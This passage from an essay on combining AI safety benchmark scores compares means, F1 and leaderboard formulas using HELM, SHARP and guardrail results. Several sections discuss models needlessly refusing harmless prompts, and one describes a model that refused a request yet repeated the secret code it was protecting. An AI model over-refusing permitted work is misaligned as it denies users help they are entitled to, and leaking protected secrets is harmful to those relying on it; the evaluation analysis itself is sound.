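HELM's results violate the premise that scores are positive, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ. Its geometric mean over the five tests is therefore zero, and would be zero even with perfect scores on the other four. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that when zeros are possible, weighted products still give the only continuous rankings that stay the same when each test's unit is changed separately and that place one model above another if it is better on every test. They also proved that none of these rankings always places a model higher for being better on one test and no worse on the others, so no formula with these properties fixes the problem.

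Negative scores, which arise, for instance, when a publisher reports each result as a gain or loss against an earlier model, cause a worse problem. Weymark and Tsui found that, under the same conditions, a single test must then decide the entire ranking. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, gives a simpler proof, whose first step can be shown with two tests. Take all the models with a positive score on the first test and a negative score on the second. Changes of unit can turn any of these pairs of scores into any other, but they don't change the scores of a model that scored zero on both tests. So either all of these models rank above the zero model or all rank below it. If they rank above it, a gain of 0.01 on the first test outweighs a loss of any size on the second. Nebel shows that the sign of the score on one test always settles the comparison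 with the zero model, and that the same test then settles every other comparison.

The geometric mean also depends on where the zero is. Converting safe rates to failure rates replaces x with 1 − x, which is not a change of unit. On HarmBench and Anthropic Red Team, Grok 4.3 has safe rates of 0.91 and 0.89, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 0.68 and 0.98. The geometric mean of the safe rates is 0.90 for Grok and 0.82 for DeepSeek, so Grok looks safer. But the geometric mean of the failure rates is 0.099 for Grok and 0.080 for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek looks safer. Rounding in the published scores is too small to explain the reversal. The arithmetic mean favours Grok both ways. Anyone who chooses the geometric mean because it doesn't depend on units still has to decide whether the natural zero is "never safe" or "never fails".

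### Interval scales

The second row of the table supports the ordinary average. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which rankings survive on interval and ratio scales, and Welsch summarises the results. If the tests share a unit but each has its own arbitrary zero, only weighted sums survive. They do so because replacing each score x on test i with ax + bᵢ multiplies every model's total by a and adds the same constant, so their order stays the same.

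The log-odds abilities described in the previous section could be an example. Fitting the model to each test separately gives each test its own zero, but all the tests share a unit, at least for those who accept log-odds as an interval scale.

This case is closely related to the first. Taking logarithms turns a change of unit into a shift of the zero, since log(ax) = log a + log x, and turns a weighted product into a weighted sum. The logarithm of the geometric mean is therefore the arithmetic mean of the logarithms.

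If tests share neither a unit nor a zero, no formula that combines them survives. Shifting the zeros separately rules out everything except weighted sums. Changing the units separately then multiplies each weight by an arbitrary factor, and if two tests have positive weights, some choice of factors will reverse the ranking of some pair of models. Only a formula that gives all the weight to a single test survives. This problem arises when a publisher averages a severity rating from 1 to 5 with a persuasion rating from 1 to 10 and claims nothing about how the levels of one relate to those of the other. Ordinal scales that share nothing permit even more rescalings and give the same result, which is related to Arrow's theorem on voting.

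Mixing scale types doesn't help. Welsch notes that some water-quality indices combine temperature, which has an arbitrary zero, with amounts of pollutants, which have a natural one, and that the ranking can stay the same under every change of units only if it depends on just one of the two. Hedden and Nebel discuss a more general theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya, in which the dimensions are divided into groups, each with its own ordinal, interval or ratio scale and no comparisons between groups. If scores can take any value, including negative ones, the ranking must depend on one group alone.

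### One scale for all tests

Far fewer formulas are ruled out when all the tests share a ratio scale, because a change of unit then multiplies every score by the same factor. Rankings by the arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean stay the same, as do rankings by the minimum. Welsch narrows the choice to the power means by also requiring that tests on which two models tie not affect which of the two ranks higher.

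Fewer formulas survive when the tests share a common ordinal scale, and most of those pick out one of the scores instead of calculating a new one. In a survey of the ordinal case, Marichal and Mesiar (2009) find that the most prominent are built only from individual scores, minimums and maximums. The median of five tests is an example. With an even number of tests, the lower or upper of the two middle scores has to be used, because averaging them would make the result depend on the spacing between scores.

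These formulas can disagree as much as the means do. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores higher than GLM 5.1 on its lowest HELM score, 0.49 to 0.46, and on its median, 0.90 to 0.81. GLM is higher on the second-lowest score, 0.80 to 0.68, and on the highest. These four results would not change under any recoding applied equally to all five tests.

### Is 0.9 the same on every test?

Most real cases depend on whether 0.9 on a jailbreak test and 0.9 on a bias test are levels of the same thing. A publisher who averages pass rates can answer that they are on an absolute scale, so 0.9 means the same on every test. Hedden and Nebel allow that percentages such as voter turnout may be on such a scale. On that reading, the theorems rule out nothing, and "A's mean pass rate exceeds B's" is a fact about pass rates.

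A result can survive a change of units without being a fact about safety. Roberts recounts that in the early 1970s, analysts measured air pollution by adding up the mass of all the pollutants. The masses shared a unit, so the totals were meaningful in the technical sense, and carbon monoxide made up more than half of the total. But US health standards allowed about 24 times as much carbon monoxide as nitrogen oxides. When researchers weighted each pollutant by how harmful it was, carbon monoxide's share fell to just over 2%. Failed prompts also share a unit, but there is no more reason to expect a failed HarmBench prompt and a failed BBQ question to do equal damage than to expect it of equal masses of two pollutants.

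The arithmetic mean assumes that a step from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth the same on both tests. The minimum assumes that score levels are comparable across tests, because it depends on whether 0.46 on XSTest is worse than 0.49 on BBQ. Raising every XSTest score by 10% would put GLM's minimum at 0.51, ahead of DeepSeek's 0.49, so the minimum assumes more than people sometimes think. The geometric mean assumes only that each test has a real zero.

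HELM's scores are weak on all of these. A model that always refuses or always answers scores about 0.5 on XSTest, so a score near 0.5 there can mean that the model cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart. On HarmBench, the same score means that the model resists about half of the harmful requests. XSTest's practical floor is therefore well above zero, which undermines both the geometric mean and the minimum. Score levels also depend on how hard the designers made the test. HarmBench scores, for example, were lower with added attack text.

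Outside evidence can supply the missing comparison. A kiloton of phosphorus feeds about as much unwanted plant growth as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so Welsch can convert one into the other and add them. The equivalent for safety would be an estimate of how much harm each kind of failure does. A school choosing a model could reasonably decide how many needless refusals it would accept to prevent one harmful reply, which would put both on one scale for the school's purposes. Another buyer could set a different rate without making a mistake. Hedden and Nebel doubt that such comparisons make sense in general, and think it nonsensical to ask whether someone is more courageous than honest, but that seems too pessimistic for someone choosing a model.

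### An objection to the theorems

In *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, Morreau and Weymark (2016) argue that the standard framework confuses a change of units with a real change. Their example concerns the welfare of two people, but it also works with two tests. Suppose a publisher ranks models by total score unless some score is below 30, in which case it ranks them by their lowest score. Model X has 40 and 70, and model Y has 50 and 50, so X leads. If both models become half as safe, X has 20 and 35 and Y has 25 and 25, so Y leads. If the publisher then halves the unit, the scores are again 40 and 70 against 50 and 50, although the models haven't improved. Y should still lead, and it does if the publisher also restates the threshold as 60. The standard framework excludes this sensible rule because it requires the same numbers to be ranked the same way whatever their unit.

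The point applies to plain sums too. In the cost and time example, if each hour of attack time counts as $50, B leads by $440 to $350. B still leads when time is measured in minutes, as long as the rate is converted to about 83 cents a minute. Hedden and Nebel conclude that there is no general reason to demand the invariance that the theorems assume.

This is right. The theorems show that a publisher who wants to add unlike scores needs constants that carry units, such as the $50, and has to defend them. They don't show that adding unlike scores is always wrong. The unweighted mean of dollars and hours also has such a constant, because it counts an hour as one dollar, even though nobody chose that rate.

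### Weights and the choice of tests

The theorems leave the weights open even where they fix the form of the formula. Luce's theorem allows any exponents, and equal ones come from the extra premise that the tests are interchangeable. That premise is a value judgement, and it can matter more than the choice of mean. GLM leads DeepSeek by 0.783 to 0.780 on the equally weighted geometric mean. DeepSeek leads by 0.80 to 0.72 if XSTest counts twice, and GLM leads by 0.82 to 0.72 if BBQ counts twice instead. Welsch takes the weights as given and mentions opinion polls and expert judgement as possible sources.

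Equal weighting also makes the combined score depend on how many tests cover each concern. Three of HELM's five tests, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team, are mainly about harmful requests, so harmful requests get three-fifths of the weight. Splitting BBQ into separate tests for race, gender and age would give bias more weight without adding any questions.

The theorems also don't establish whether the sub-scores measure safety, because they take the list of tests as given. HELM Safety has no test of deception, so lying to users doesn't lower a model's combined score under any of these formulas.

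## The quantity each average reproduces

The theorems about units rule out very little when every sub-score is a pass rate, so a publisher needs another reason to prefer one average to another. Computer engineers faced the same problem when they tried to summarize a machine's speed on several programs. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) proposes starting from a total that people care about and choosing the average that tracks it. For computers, Smith took that total to be time, because a machine that finishes a set of programs sooner can do more work.

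### Smith's three computers

Smith's example has two programs, each with 100 million arithmetic operations, and three computers.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds on program 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Seconds on program 2 | 1000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total seconds | 1001 | 110 | 40 |
| Speed on program 1 (million operations per second) | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Speed on program 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
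| Arithmetic mean of speeds | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean of speeds | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean of speeds | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 3 finishes the two programs together 25 times as fast as computer 1, yet computer 1 has ten times the arithmetic mean speed. The geometric mean is the same for computers 1 and 2, although computer 1 takes nine times as long. Only the harmonic mean of the speeds agrees with total time.

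The reason is a short calculation. Suppose each of n programs has F operations, and program i takes Tᵢ seconds, so its speed is F/Tᵢ. The harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of the reciprocals Tᵢ/F, which comes to nF/(T₁ + … + Tₙ). That is the total number of operations divided by the total time. (Smith also used this argument against Fleming and Wallace, who recommended the geometric mean for results relative to a reference machine.)

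Smith's conclusion that nobody should take the arithmetic mean of speeds is too strong. In *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, John gives the example of a computer that spends half of each day on circuit simulations and half on chemistry. Because the two jobs get equal time instead of equal work, the number of operations per day is proportional to the arithmetic mean of the speeds. Computer 1 would get the most done on that schedule.

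John's general rule covers any rate A/B, such as operations per second. The harmonic mean gives the overall rate if A is the same for every test, and the arithmetic mean gives it if B is the same. If both vary, the arithmetic mean weighted by B and the harmonic mean weighted by A both give the overall rate.

An average is the single value that could replace every sub-score without changing some overall quantity. If that quantity is the sum of the sub-scores, the average is the arithmetic mean. If it is their product, the average is the geometric mean, and if it is the sum of their reciprocals, the average is the harmonic mean. A publisher who defends a safety average this way has to name a quantity that matters to someone.

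### Arithmetic mean: expected failures and expected harm

Let wᵢ be the share of a model's real traffic that falls in domain i, and let fᵢ be the model's failure rate there. The weighted arithmetic mean w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ is the expected number of failures per prompt. This holds even if failures cluster, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

HELM's equally weighted means for GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are almost the same, 0.812 and 0.806. But weighting the tests by their numbers of prompts gives 0.88 for GLM and 0.76 for DeepSeek, mainly because BBQ has 999 of the 2,944 prompts and GLM did far better on it. GLM's equally weighted mean of 0.812 is the score to expect if someone picks one of the five tests at random and then picks a random prompt from that test.

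Neither set of weights matches real use. In Yu and colleagues' WildChat figures, only about 7% of messages fell into the four categories of harmful request. Smith observed that people given a time in seconds ask which programs the computer was running, but are less likely to ask when given a speed. Readers given a safety score of 0.81 are likewise less likely to ask which requests were tested.

Multiplying each term by sᵢ, the average severity of a failure in that domain, converts expected failures into expected harm. The result, w₁f₁s₁ + … + wₙfₙsₙ, is an amount of harm per prompt only if the severities are on a ratio scale, where zero means no harm.

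Suppose model A fails on 10% of prompts, always at severity 1, and model B fails on 3%, always at severity 4. If safe replies score zero, the expected harm is 0.10 for A and 0.12 for B. If the rubric had numbered the same two levels 2 and 5, the figures would be 0.20 and 0.15, and A would look worse. Both versions put the two levels three points apart, but the second widens the gap between a safe reply and the mildest failure from one point to two. Expected harm is meaningful only after someone has decided how large that gap should be.

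Expected harm is also the same for one catastrophe as for a thousand failures that are each a thousandth as bad. This may be acceptable to a company handling customer complaints but not to a hospital.

### Geometric mean: passing every stage

Some tasks go well only if every step does. An AI agent might read an email, look up a customer's record and write a reply, and a failure at any of these steps could expose private data. If the steps are independent and step i is safe with probability xᵢ, the whole task is safe with probability x₁ × … × xₙ. The geometric mean is the nth root of this product, which is the safe rate that n equally reliable steps would each need to give the same probability. John mentions an engineering parallel, the average gain per stage of an amplifier whose stages each multiply the signal.

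For a task with one prompt from each HELM test, the product of the scores is 0.295 for GLM and 0.288 for DeepSeek. If the scores were probabilities and the failures were independent, each model would complete the task without a failure a little less than 30% of the time. This is easier to interpret than the geometric means, which are both about 0.78 and could make the models seem much safer.

Layered safeguards call for a different product, that of their failure rates. An attack that has to get past an input filter, the model's own training and an output filter succeeds only when all three fail.

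This explains the reversal between Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the previous section. Given one HarmBench prompt and one Anthropic Red Team prompt, and assuming independence, Grok would handle both safely 81% of the time and DeepSeek 67%. Grok would fail on both about 1.0% of the time and DeepSeek 0.6%. The geometric mean of safe rates ranks the models by their chance of handling both prompts safely, and the geometric mean of failure rates ranks them by their chance of failing on both. The safe rates are the ones to use here because a single harmful reply can do damage and the two tests are not layers of one defence.

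Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the sub-scores determine only a range for the chance of passing every stage. That chance is at most the lowest sub-score and at least the sum of the sub-scores minus n − 1. The range is 0.06 to 0.46 for GLM and 0.03 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so the small difference between their products is no evidence about which model would pass all five stages more often.

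### SHARP and the chance of any harm

*SHARP*, a framework for measuring social harm, turns the product around to estimate the chance that something goes wrong. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, had three language models judge the replies of 11 models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (roughly, whether its claims are sound), with higher scores meaning more harm. The four scores combine as

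H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

This is the standard formula for the chance that at least one of four independent failures occurs. It equals 1 − G⁴, where G is the geometric mean of the four values 1 − hᵢ. Abhishek and colleagues also take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum of risks, L. They call the independence assumption a heuristic and say their scores are not calibrated probabilities of real-world harm.

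The independence assumption fails when two scores record the same fault. Suppose a reply stereotypes a group, and the judges give it 0.5 for bias and 0.5 for fairness. If we treat those scores as probabilities, the formula gives a 0.75 chance of at least one harm. But if both scores reflect the same sentence, the chance is still 0.5, and if the two faults never occur together, it is 1.0. The scores are identical in each case, so we can't determine the correct chance from them alone.

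A leaderboard that publishes only averages has a further problem, because applying the formula to averages overstates the result. Mistral Large's mean scores on the four dimensions are 0.215, 0.214, 0.174 and 0.258, for which the formula gives 0.62. Abhishek and colleagues applied the formula to each prompt and then averaged the results, which gives 0.41. The four harms tend to occur on the same prompts, so fewer prompts are affected than one would expect from the averages. The overstatement ranges from 25% to 51% across all 11 models, but their order stays the same.

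Abhishek and colleagues tried to test independence by correlating the four scores across prompts. The average correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the model, but only from 0.01 to 0.48 among the 5% of prompts with the highest L. They take these lower correlations as support for multiplying the scores where the risk is greatest.

This is weak support, because they selected those prompts by the sum of the four risks. A prompt can make the top 5% through one extreme score or several fairly high ones, which tends to lower the correlation within the group. Similarly, a university that admits students on their combined maths and essay marks will find a weaker link between the two marks among its students than among its applicants.

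Correlation across prompts also doesn't test the formula's assumption of independence within each prompt. Bias and unfairness could both be more likely on some prompts than on others and still occur independently on any given prompt. Testing the assumption would require many replies to the same prompt, and SHARP used one.

SHARP's scores are reasonable evidence about which models are riskier on these prompts, but an H of 0.41 shouldn't be read as a 41% chance of harm. SHARP's main statistic is the average of L over each model's worst 5% of prompts. Abhishek and colleagues also ranked the models using only the largest of the four scores on each prompt, which is the chance of any harm if the harms overlap completely. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.955.

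### Minimum: a user who picks the weakest domain

All the totals so far apply only when prompts arrive without regard to the model's weaknesses. An attacker who knows the weaknesses can send every request to the domain where the model does worst. The safe rate on those requests is the minimum domain score, which requires neither traffic weights nor an assumption of independence.

But the minimum should include only tests on which a failure helps the attacker. DeepSeek has the higher minimum over HELM's five tests only because of GLM's low XSTest score, which may reflect needless refusals that don't help an attacker. On HELM's three tests of harmful requests, GLM's lowest score is 0.80 and DeepSeek's is 0.68, so GLM is the safer of the two against this attacker.

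Most models will face both kinds of user. On the same three tests, DeepSeek has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.88 to GLM's 0.87. If a share p of harmful requests comes from people who pick the weakest domain and the rest is spread evenly, the expected safe rate is p times the minimum plus (1 − p) times the mean. DeepSeek has the higher expected safe rate when p is below 10%, and GLM does when p is above 10%. Rounding in the published scores could put the crossover anywhere from about 2.5% to 17.5%. The choice between the minimum and the mean then depends on who is using the model, and a company might have data on that.

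The minimum also depends on how finely a publisher divides the tests. A test's worst category can't have a higher safe rate than the test as a whole, so reporting HarmBench by category could lower a model's minimum without any change in the model.

### Harmonic mean: testing until a fixed number of failures

Suppose testers in each domain keep going until they have found ten failures. In one domain this takes 100 attempts, and in the other it takes 1,000. The failure rates are 10% and 1%, with an arithmetic mean of 5.5%. But the testers found 20 failures in 1,100 attempts, a pooled rate of 1.82%. The harmonic mean gives the same answer:

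2 / (1/0.10 + 1/0.01) = 2/110 = 0.0182

This follows from John's rule, because the number of failures is the same in both domains. John lists a close equivalent, the rate at which a processor mispredicts the next instruction. The harmonic mean is right for that rate if every program has the same number of mispredictions.

The pooled rate correctly describes the testing but is usually a poor guide to deployment. It gives the safer domain ten times the weight of the other only because failures there took longer to find. Users who send equal numbers of prompts to the two domains will see failures 5.5% of the time, so reporting 1.82% would understate their risk by two-thirds.

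The harmonic mean is the better choice when the quantity of interest is total effort. An attacker who wants one success in each domain needs 10 attempts on average in the first and 100 in the second. Two successes in 110 attempts is a success rate of 1.82% per attempt.

The harmonic mean of safe rates reproduces the expected number of attempts a user needs to get one good reply on each of HELM's five tests, assuming the user retries until each test succeeds and every attempt is independent. This number is the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. GLM and DeepSeek swap ranks under the harmonic mean, but their expected totals, both nearly seven attempts, differ by less than 0.01.

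### F1 and guardrail models

The best-known harmonic mean in safety testing is F1, a common score for guardrail models. These are classifiers that screen the prompts going into a chatbot or the replies coming out of it. Let TP be the number of harmful items that the guard flags, FN the number of harmful items it misses, FP the number of safe items it flags by mistake, and TN the number of safe items it lets through. F1 combines two rates:

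- Precision, TP/(TP + FP), is the share of flagged items that are harmful.
- Recall, TP/(TP + FN), is the share of harmful items that the guard flags.

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, considers F1 unsuitable for most of the contexts in which people use it. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F*, point out that an average of precision and recall is not itself a probability. Still, F1 does reduce to counts. Precision and recall have the same numerator, so by John's rule their harmonic mean is the sum of the numerators over the sum of the denominators:

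F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The 2 in the formula for F1 makes it awkward to put into words. Hand and colleagues therefore suggest converting F1 to F1/(2 − F1), which they call F-star. F-star equals TP/(TP + FP + FN), which is the number of harmful items the guard flagged divided by the number of items that are harmful, flagged or both. It always ranks guards in the same order as F1.

TN doesn't appear in either formula, so F1 depends on the mix of safe and harmful items in the test. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (*HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, 2026) ran their guard twice on the same 945 chatbot replies, only 61 of them harmful, using different test software each time.

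| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies missed, of 61 | 10 | 11 |
| Safe replies flagged, of 884 | 23 | 38 |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | 0.026 | 0.043 |
| F1 | 0.756 | 0.671 |
| F-star | 0.607 | 0.505 |
| Harmonic mean of 1 − FPR and 1 − FNR | 0.900 | 0.883 |

One more miss and 15 more false alarms lowered F1 from 0.756 to 0.671. Because so few replies were harmful, those false alarms made up a large share of the replies the guard flagged. If half the replies had been harmful and the second run's error rates had stayed the same, F1 would have been 0.88.

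This makes averages of F1 hard to interpret. The headline figure in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is the plain average of F1 on three sets of prompts. Two of these are ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic, and XSTest, where 44% are unsafe. A guard with the same error rates on both, equal to those in the second run above, would score about 0.69 on ToxicChat and 0.88 on XSTest. Artificial Analysis also shows recall and the share of safe content allowed separately, which avoids the problem.

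Sets with no safe items are an extreme case. False alarms are then impossible, so precision is always 1 and a guard that flags everything gets a perfect F1. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) average F1 over six tests of guards for AI agents. One of the six, AgentHazard, has only unsafe items, and they acknowledge that it can't measure false alarms. Their guard leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 88.15 to 84.17 over all six tests, and would still lead by 85.9 to 82.3 without AgentHazard. F1 also overstates recall on such sets. Oblakov and colleagues report an F1 of 0.953 on 156 attacks, but their guard caught 91% of them.

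Oblakov and colleagues rank 35 guards by the geometric mean of 19 scores, seven of which are recall alone because those groups of tests have no safe items. Their own guard gets 0.7432, so the product of its 19 scores is 0.7432 to the 19th power, or about 0.0036. That product would be the chance of passing 19 independent stages if each score were the chance of passing one stage. It isn't a probability here, because several of the scores are F1 values and no message goes through all 19 groups of tests.

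### The GuardRate formula

The GuardRate leaderboard, run by the guardrail developer HiveTrace, avoids F1's dependence on the mix of safe and harmful items. Its score for each dataset is the harmonic mean of 1 − FPR (the share of safe items let through) and 1 − FNR (the share of harmful items caught). Each rate is calculated from only one kind of item, so changing the proportion of harmful items does not by itself change the score. In the two runs above, this score would have fallen only from 0.900 to 0.883.

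But the score doesn't reduce to counts as F1 does, because its two rates have different numerators:

2 × TN × TP / [TN × (TP + FN) + TP × (TN + FP)]

The formula gives the accuracy in an imaginary test that continues until the guard has made equal numbers of correct decisions on safe and harmful items. Because it multiplies counts of safe items by counts of harmful ones, the result generally isn't a share of the items in the actual test. With the error rates of the second run, 100 correct decisions of each kind would take about 104 safe items and 122 harmful ones, for an accuracy of 200/226, or 0.88. The arithmetic mean of the two rates, 0.888, is simpler to interpret because it is the expected accuracy on traffic that is half safe and half harmful.

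GuardRate then takes the harmonic mean across the datasets in each group and the geometric mean across groups. HiveTrace uses these means so that a weak result pulls the score down. That is a preference for even scores, and it doesn't identify a total that either mean reproduces. HiveTrace overstates the effect when it says that the weakest dataset defines the group score, since datasets scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.54.

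Expected errors are more useful to a buyer than F1 or the GuardRate score. On the same set of replies, Oblakov and colleagues found that another guard, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, missed 43% of harmful replies but flagged fewer than 0.5% of safe ones. Its F1 was 0.71, against 0.76 for their own guard in the first run. The GuardRate formula would give a much wider gap, with 0.73 for YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B and 0.90 for their own guard.

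If 100 of every 10,000 replies are harmful, YuFeng would miss about 43 of them and wrongly block fewer than 50 safe replies. HiveTraceGuard-Pro would miss about 16 and wrongly block about 257. These estimates are rough because the miss rates come from only 61 harmful replies. On these figures, HiveTraceGuard-Pro is the better choice only if a miss does at least eight to ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

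## How far a strong result can offset a weak one

If no single total settles which average to use, the choice is a value judgement about how far a strong result may make up for a weak one. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, describes a model that correctly refused a request for a secret code but repeated the code while explaining why. It did well on refusal and badly on confidentiality. Averaging the two would give it half marks, even though the refusal did not keep the code secret. Reynolds argues that any rule for combining such judgements needs its own evidence that it fits what the test is meant to measure.

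### Power means and marginal weights

The four averages belong to one family, the power means:

M = [(x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

The power mean with exponent p is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. The lower p is, the less a strong result can offset a weak one.

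The marginal weight of a sub-score is the rate at which the mean rises as that sub-score improves. For a power mean it is (1/n) × (M/xᵢ)^(1−p). *On Human Development Indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2018) gives this formula in slightly different notation. In the arithmetic mean, every test has a weight of 1/n. In the geometric mean, the weight is proportional to 1/xᵢ. In the harmonic mean, it is proportional to 1/xᵢ², so if the model scores a third as much on one test as on another, the lower-scoring test has nine times the weight.

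Suppose one model scores 70 on each of three tests and another scores 90, 90 and 30.

| Average | 70/70/70 | 90/90/30 | 100/100/30 | Points gained on a 90 that offset one point lost on the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 70 | 70 | 76.7 | 1 |
| Geometric (p → 0) | 70 | 62.4 | 66.9 | 3 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 70 | 54 | 56.3 | 9 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 70 | 30 | 30 | No gain is enough |

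The last column holds for small changes. The third column shows that under the geometric and harmonic means, the uneven model would still score lower than the steady one even with perfect results on the other two tests.

None of these exchange rates is correct in general. Few people would let a high score for politeness offset a 30 for refusing to help with chemical weapons, but many would let it offset a 30 for declining to write rude limericks. Using the minimum as the overall score has a separate justification, but only where attackers pick the weakest domain.

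### Safety and usefulness in one score

Several recent papers use the harmonic mean to combine safety with usefulness, because a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, train models to look up safety rules only when a request seems to need them. They take the harmonic mean of the safe rate on harmful prompts, the compliance rate on harmless ones, and accuracy on reasoning problems.

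One of their two reasons is that the harmonic mean is often preferred for rates and ratios. That is true of rates that share a numerator, such as precision and recall, but these three rates count different things on different prompts, and their harmonic mean isn't the rate of anything.

Their other reason is that an arithmetic mean lets a high score hide a low one, whereas the harmonic mean is high only if every score is high. This is right in principle but makes almost no difference to their results. Wang and colleagues compare six versions of each of three models, and for each model the two means rank the six versions in the same order. The harmonic mean is only slightly lower than the arithmetic mean unless the scores are very uneven. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a rival method, SafeChain, scored only 66% for safety, 92% for compliance and 78% for reasoning. Its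 harmonic mean is 77.2 and its arithmetic mean is 78.6.

The results are most uneven among the individual tests. Each of the three figures is an arithmetic mean of five test scores, so strong scores can offset a weak one before the harmonic mean is applied. Any objection to masking therefore applies to these arithmetic means as well as to the way the three figures are combined. With rule lookup but no extra training, the same 4-billion-parameter model refused 79% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, but its compliance figure was still 77% because it did well on the other four tests. This version leads SafeChain by 82.6 to 77.2 on the published harmonic means, but SafeChain leads by 73.3 to 70.4 when the harmonic mean is taken over all fifteen test scores.

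The harmonic mean is most sensitive to the lower score, which may not be the safety score. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests safeguards for AI agents and reports the harmonic mean of an agent's score on harmless tasks and 100 minus its harm score. With the Kimi-2.5 model, an agent with no safeguard had a harm score of 36.9. Adding ToolSafe, an existing safeguard, cut the harm score to 6.6, but the combined score fell from 74.6 to 68.7 because the agent scored lower on harmless tasks.

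These figures imply that the agent's score on harmless tasks dropped from about 91 to about 54. The unguarded agent therefore has 63 for safety and 91 for usefulness, against 93 and 54 for the guarded one. With equal weights, the unguarded agent wins under every power mean from the arithmetic mean down to the minimum, because both its total and its minimum are higher. The guarded agent comes first only if safety gets more weight, about 55% in the arithmetic mean and about 59% in the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is the less cautious choice here because it penalizes the guarded agent's low usefulness more heavily.

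*SLIM* (2026), a paper on merging several trained models into one, uses an arithmetic mean for the same purpose. Its balanced safety score is (R_h + 100 − R_b)/2, where R_h is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refuses and R_b is the percentage of harmless prompts that it refuses. A model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything both score 50. The harmonic mean gives both models zero, which seems preferable.

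But a model that ignores the prompt and refuses at random, with probability r, has a balanced score (the arithmetic mean) of 50 whatever r is, so 50 always marks a model that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Its harmonic mean is 200r(1 − r), which is 0 if it always refuses, 18 if it refuses 90% of the time and 50 if it refuses half the time. The arithmetic mean is therefore better for judging whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, while the harmonic mean is better for ruling out models that refuse nearly all harmless requests or comply with nearly all harmful ones. Even so, a model that refuses half of all requests at random isn't safe, and it gets the same score of 50 on both means.

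A publisher can avoid choosing between the two by requiring both qualities on the same item. Reynolds wrote pairs of similar prompts that call for different responses, and counted a pair only if the model completed the task and kept to the policy on both prompts. Three small models did this on 12 of 24 pairs, although 67% of all their outputs completed the task and 85% kept to the policy. This was a pilot with 18 prompts, which Reynolds labelled alone. If each pair held one harmful and one harmless request, a model that always refused or always answered would score zero, and one that refused half the time at random would score 25% on average. This share of pairs is easier to explain than a harmonic mean.

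### Failure rates reverse the penalty

The advice to use a geometric or harmonic mean to penalise weak results applies to scores where higher is better. For failure rates, where lower is better, these means can have the opposite effect. Suppose model A fails 0.5% of the time in one domain and 6% in another, while model B fails 2% of the time in both.

| | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
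| Arithmetic mean of failure rates | 3.25% | 2% | B |
| Geometric mean of failure rates | 1.73% | 2% | A |
| Harmonic mean of failure rates | 0.92% | 2% | A |
| Arithmetic mean of safe rates | 0.9675 | 0.98 | B |
| Geometric mean of safe rates | 0.967 | 0.98 | B |
| Harmonic mean of safe rates | 0.967 | 0.98 | B |

With 1,000 prompts in each domain, A would fail 65 times and B 40 times. The geometric mean of failure rates still ranks A as safer because it compares rates by their ratios. A's rate is a quarter of B's in the first domain and three times B's in the second, so its fourfold advantage outweighs its threefold disadvantage. The geometric mean of safe rates behaves almost like the arithmetic mean, because the safe rates are all close to 1 and their ratios hardly differ from 1.

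The arithmetic mean gives the same ranking whether it averages safe rates or failure rates, because the mean of 1 − x is one minus the mean of x. No other power mean always does this. This is useful when some tests in a battery report safe rates and others report failure rates.

The harmonic mean of failure rates lets a good result offset a bad one the most, even though people adopt the harmonic mean to prevent this. If A's failure rate in its bad domain rose tenfold, from 6% to 60%, the harmonic mean would rise only from 0.92% to 0.99%. However badly A did in that domain, the mean would stay below 1%, which is twice the rate in A's good domain.

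Wang and colleagues saw this problem and call it crucial to convert over-refusal rates into compliance rates before taking the harmonic mean. In their data, the fully trained 4-billion-parameter model refuses 6% of harmless prompts, and the untrained version with rule look-up refuses 23%. Without this conversion, their harmonic means would be about 16 and 45, so the version that refuses more harmless prompts would score far higher.

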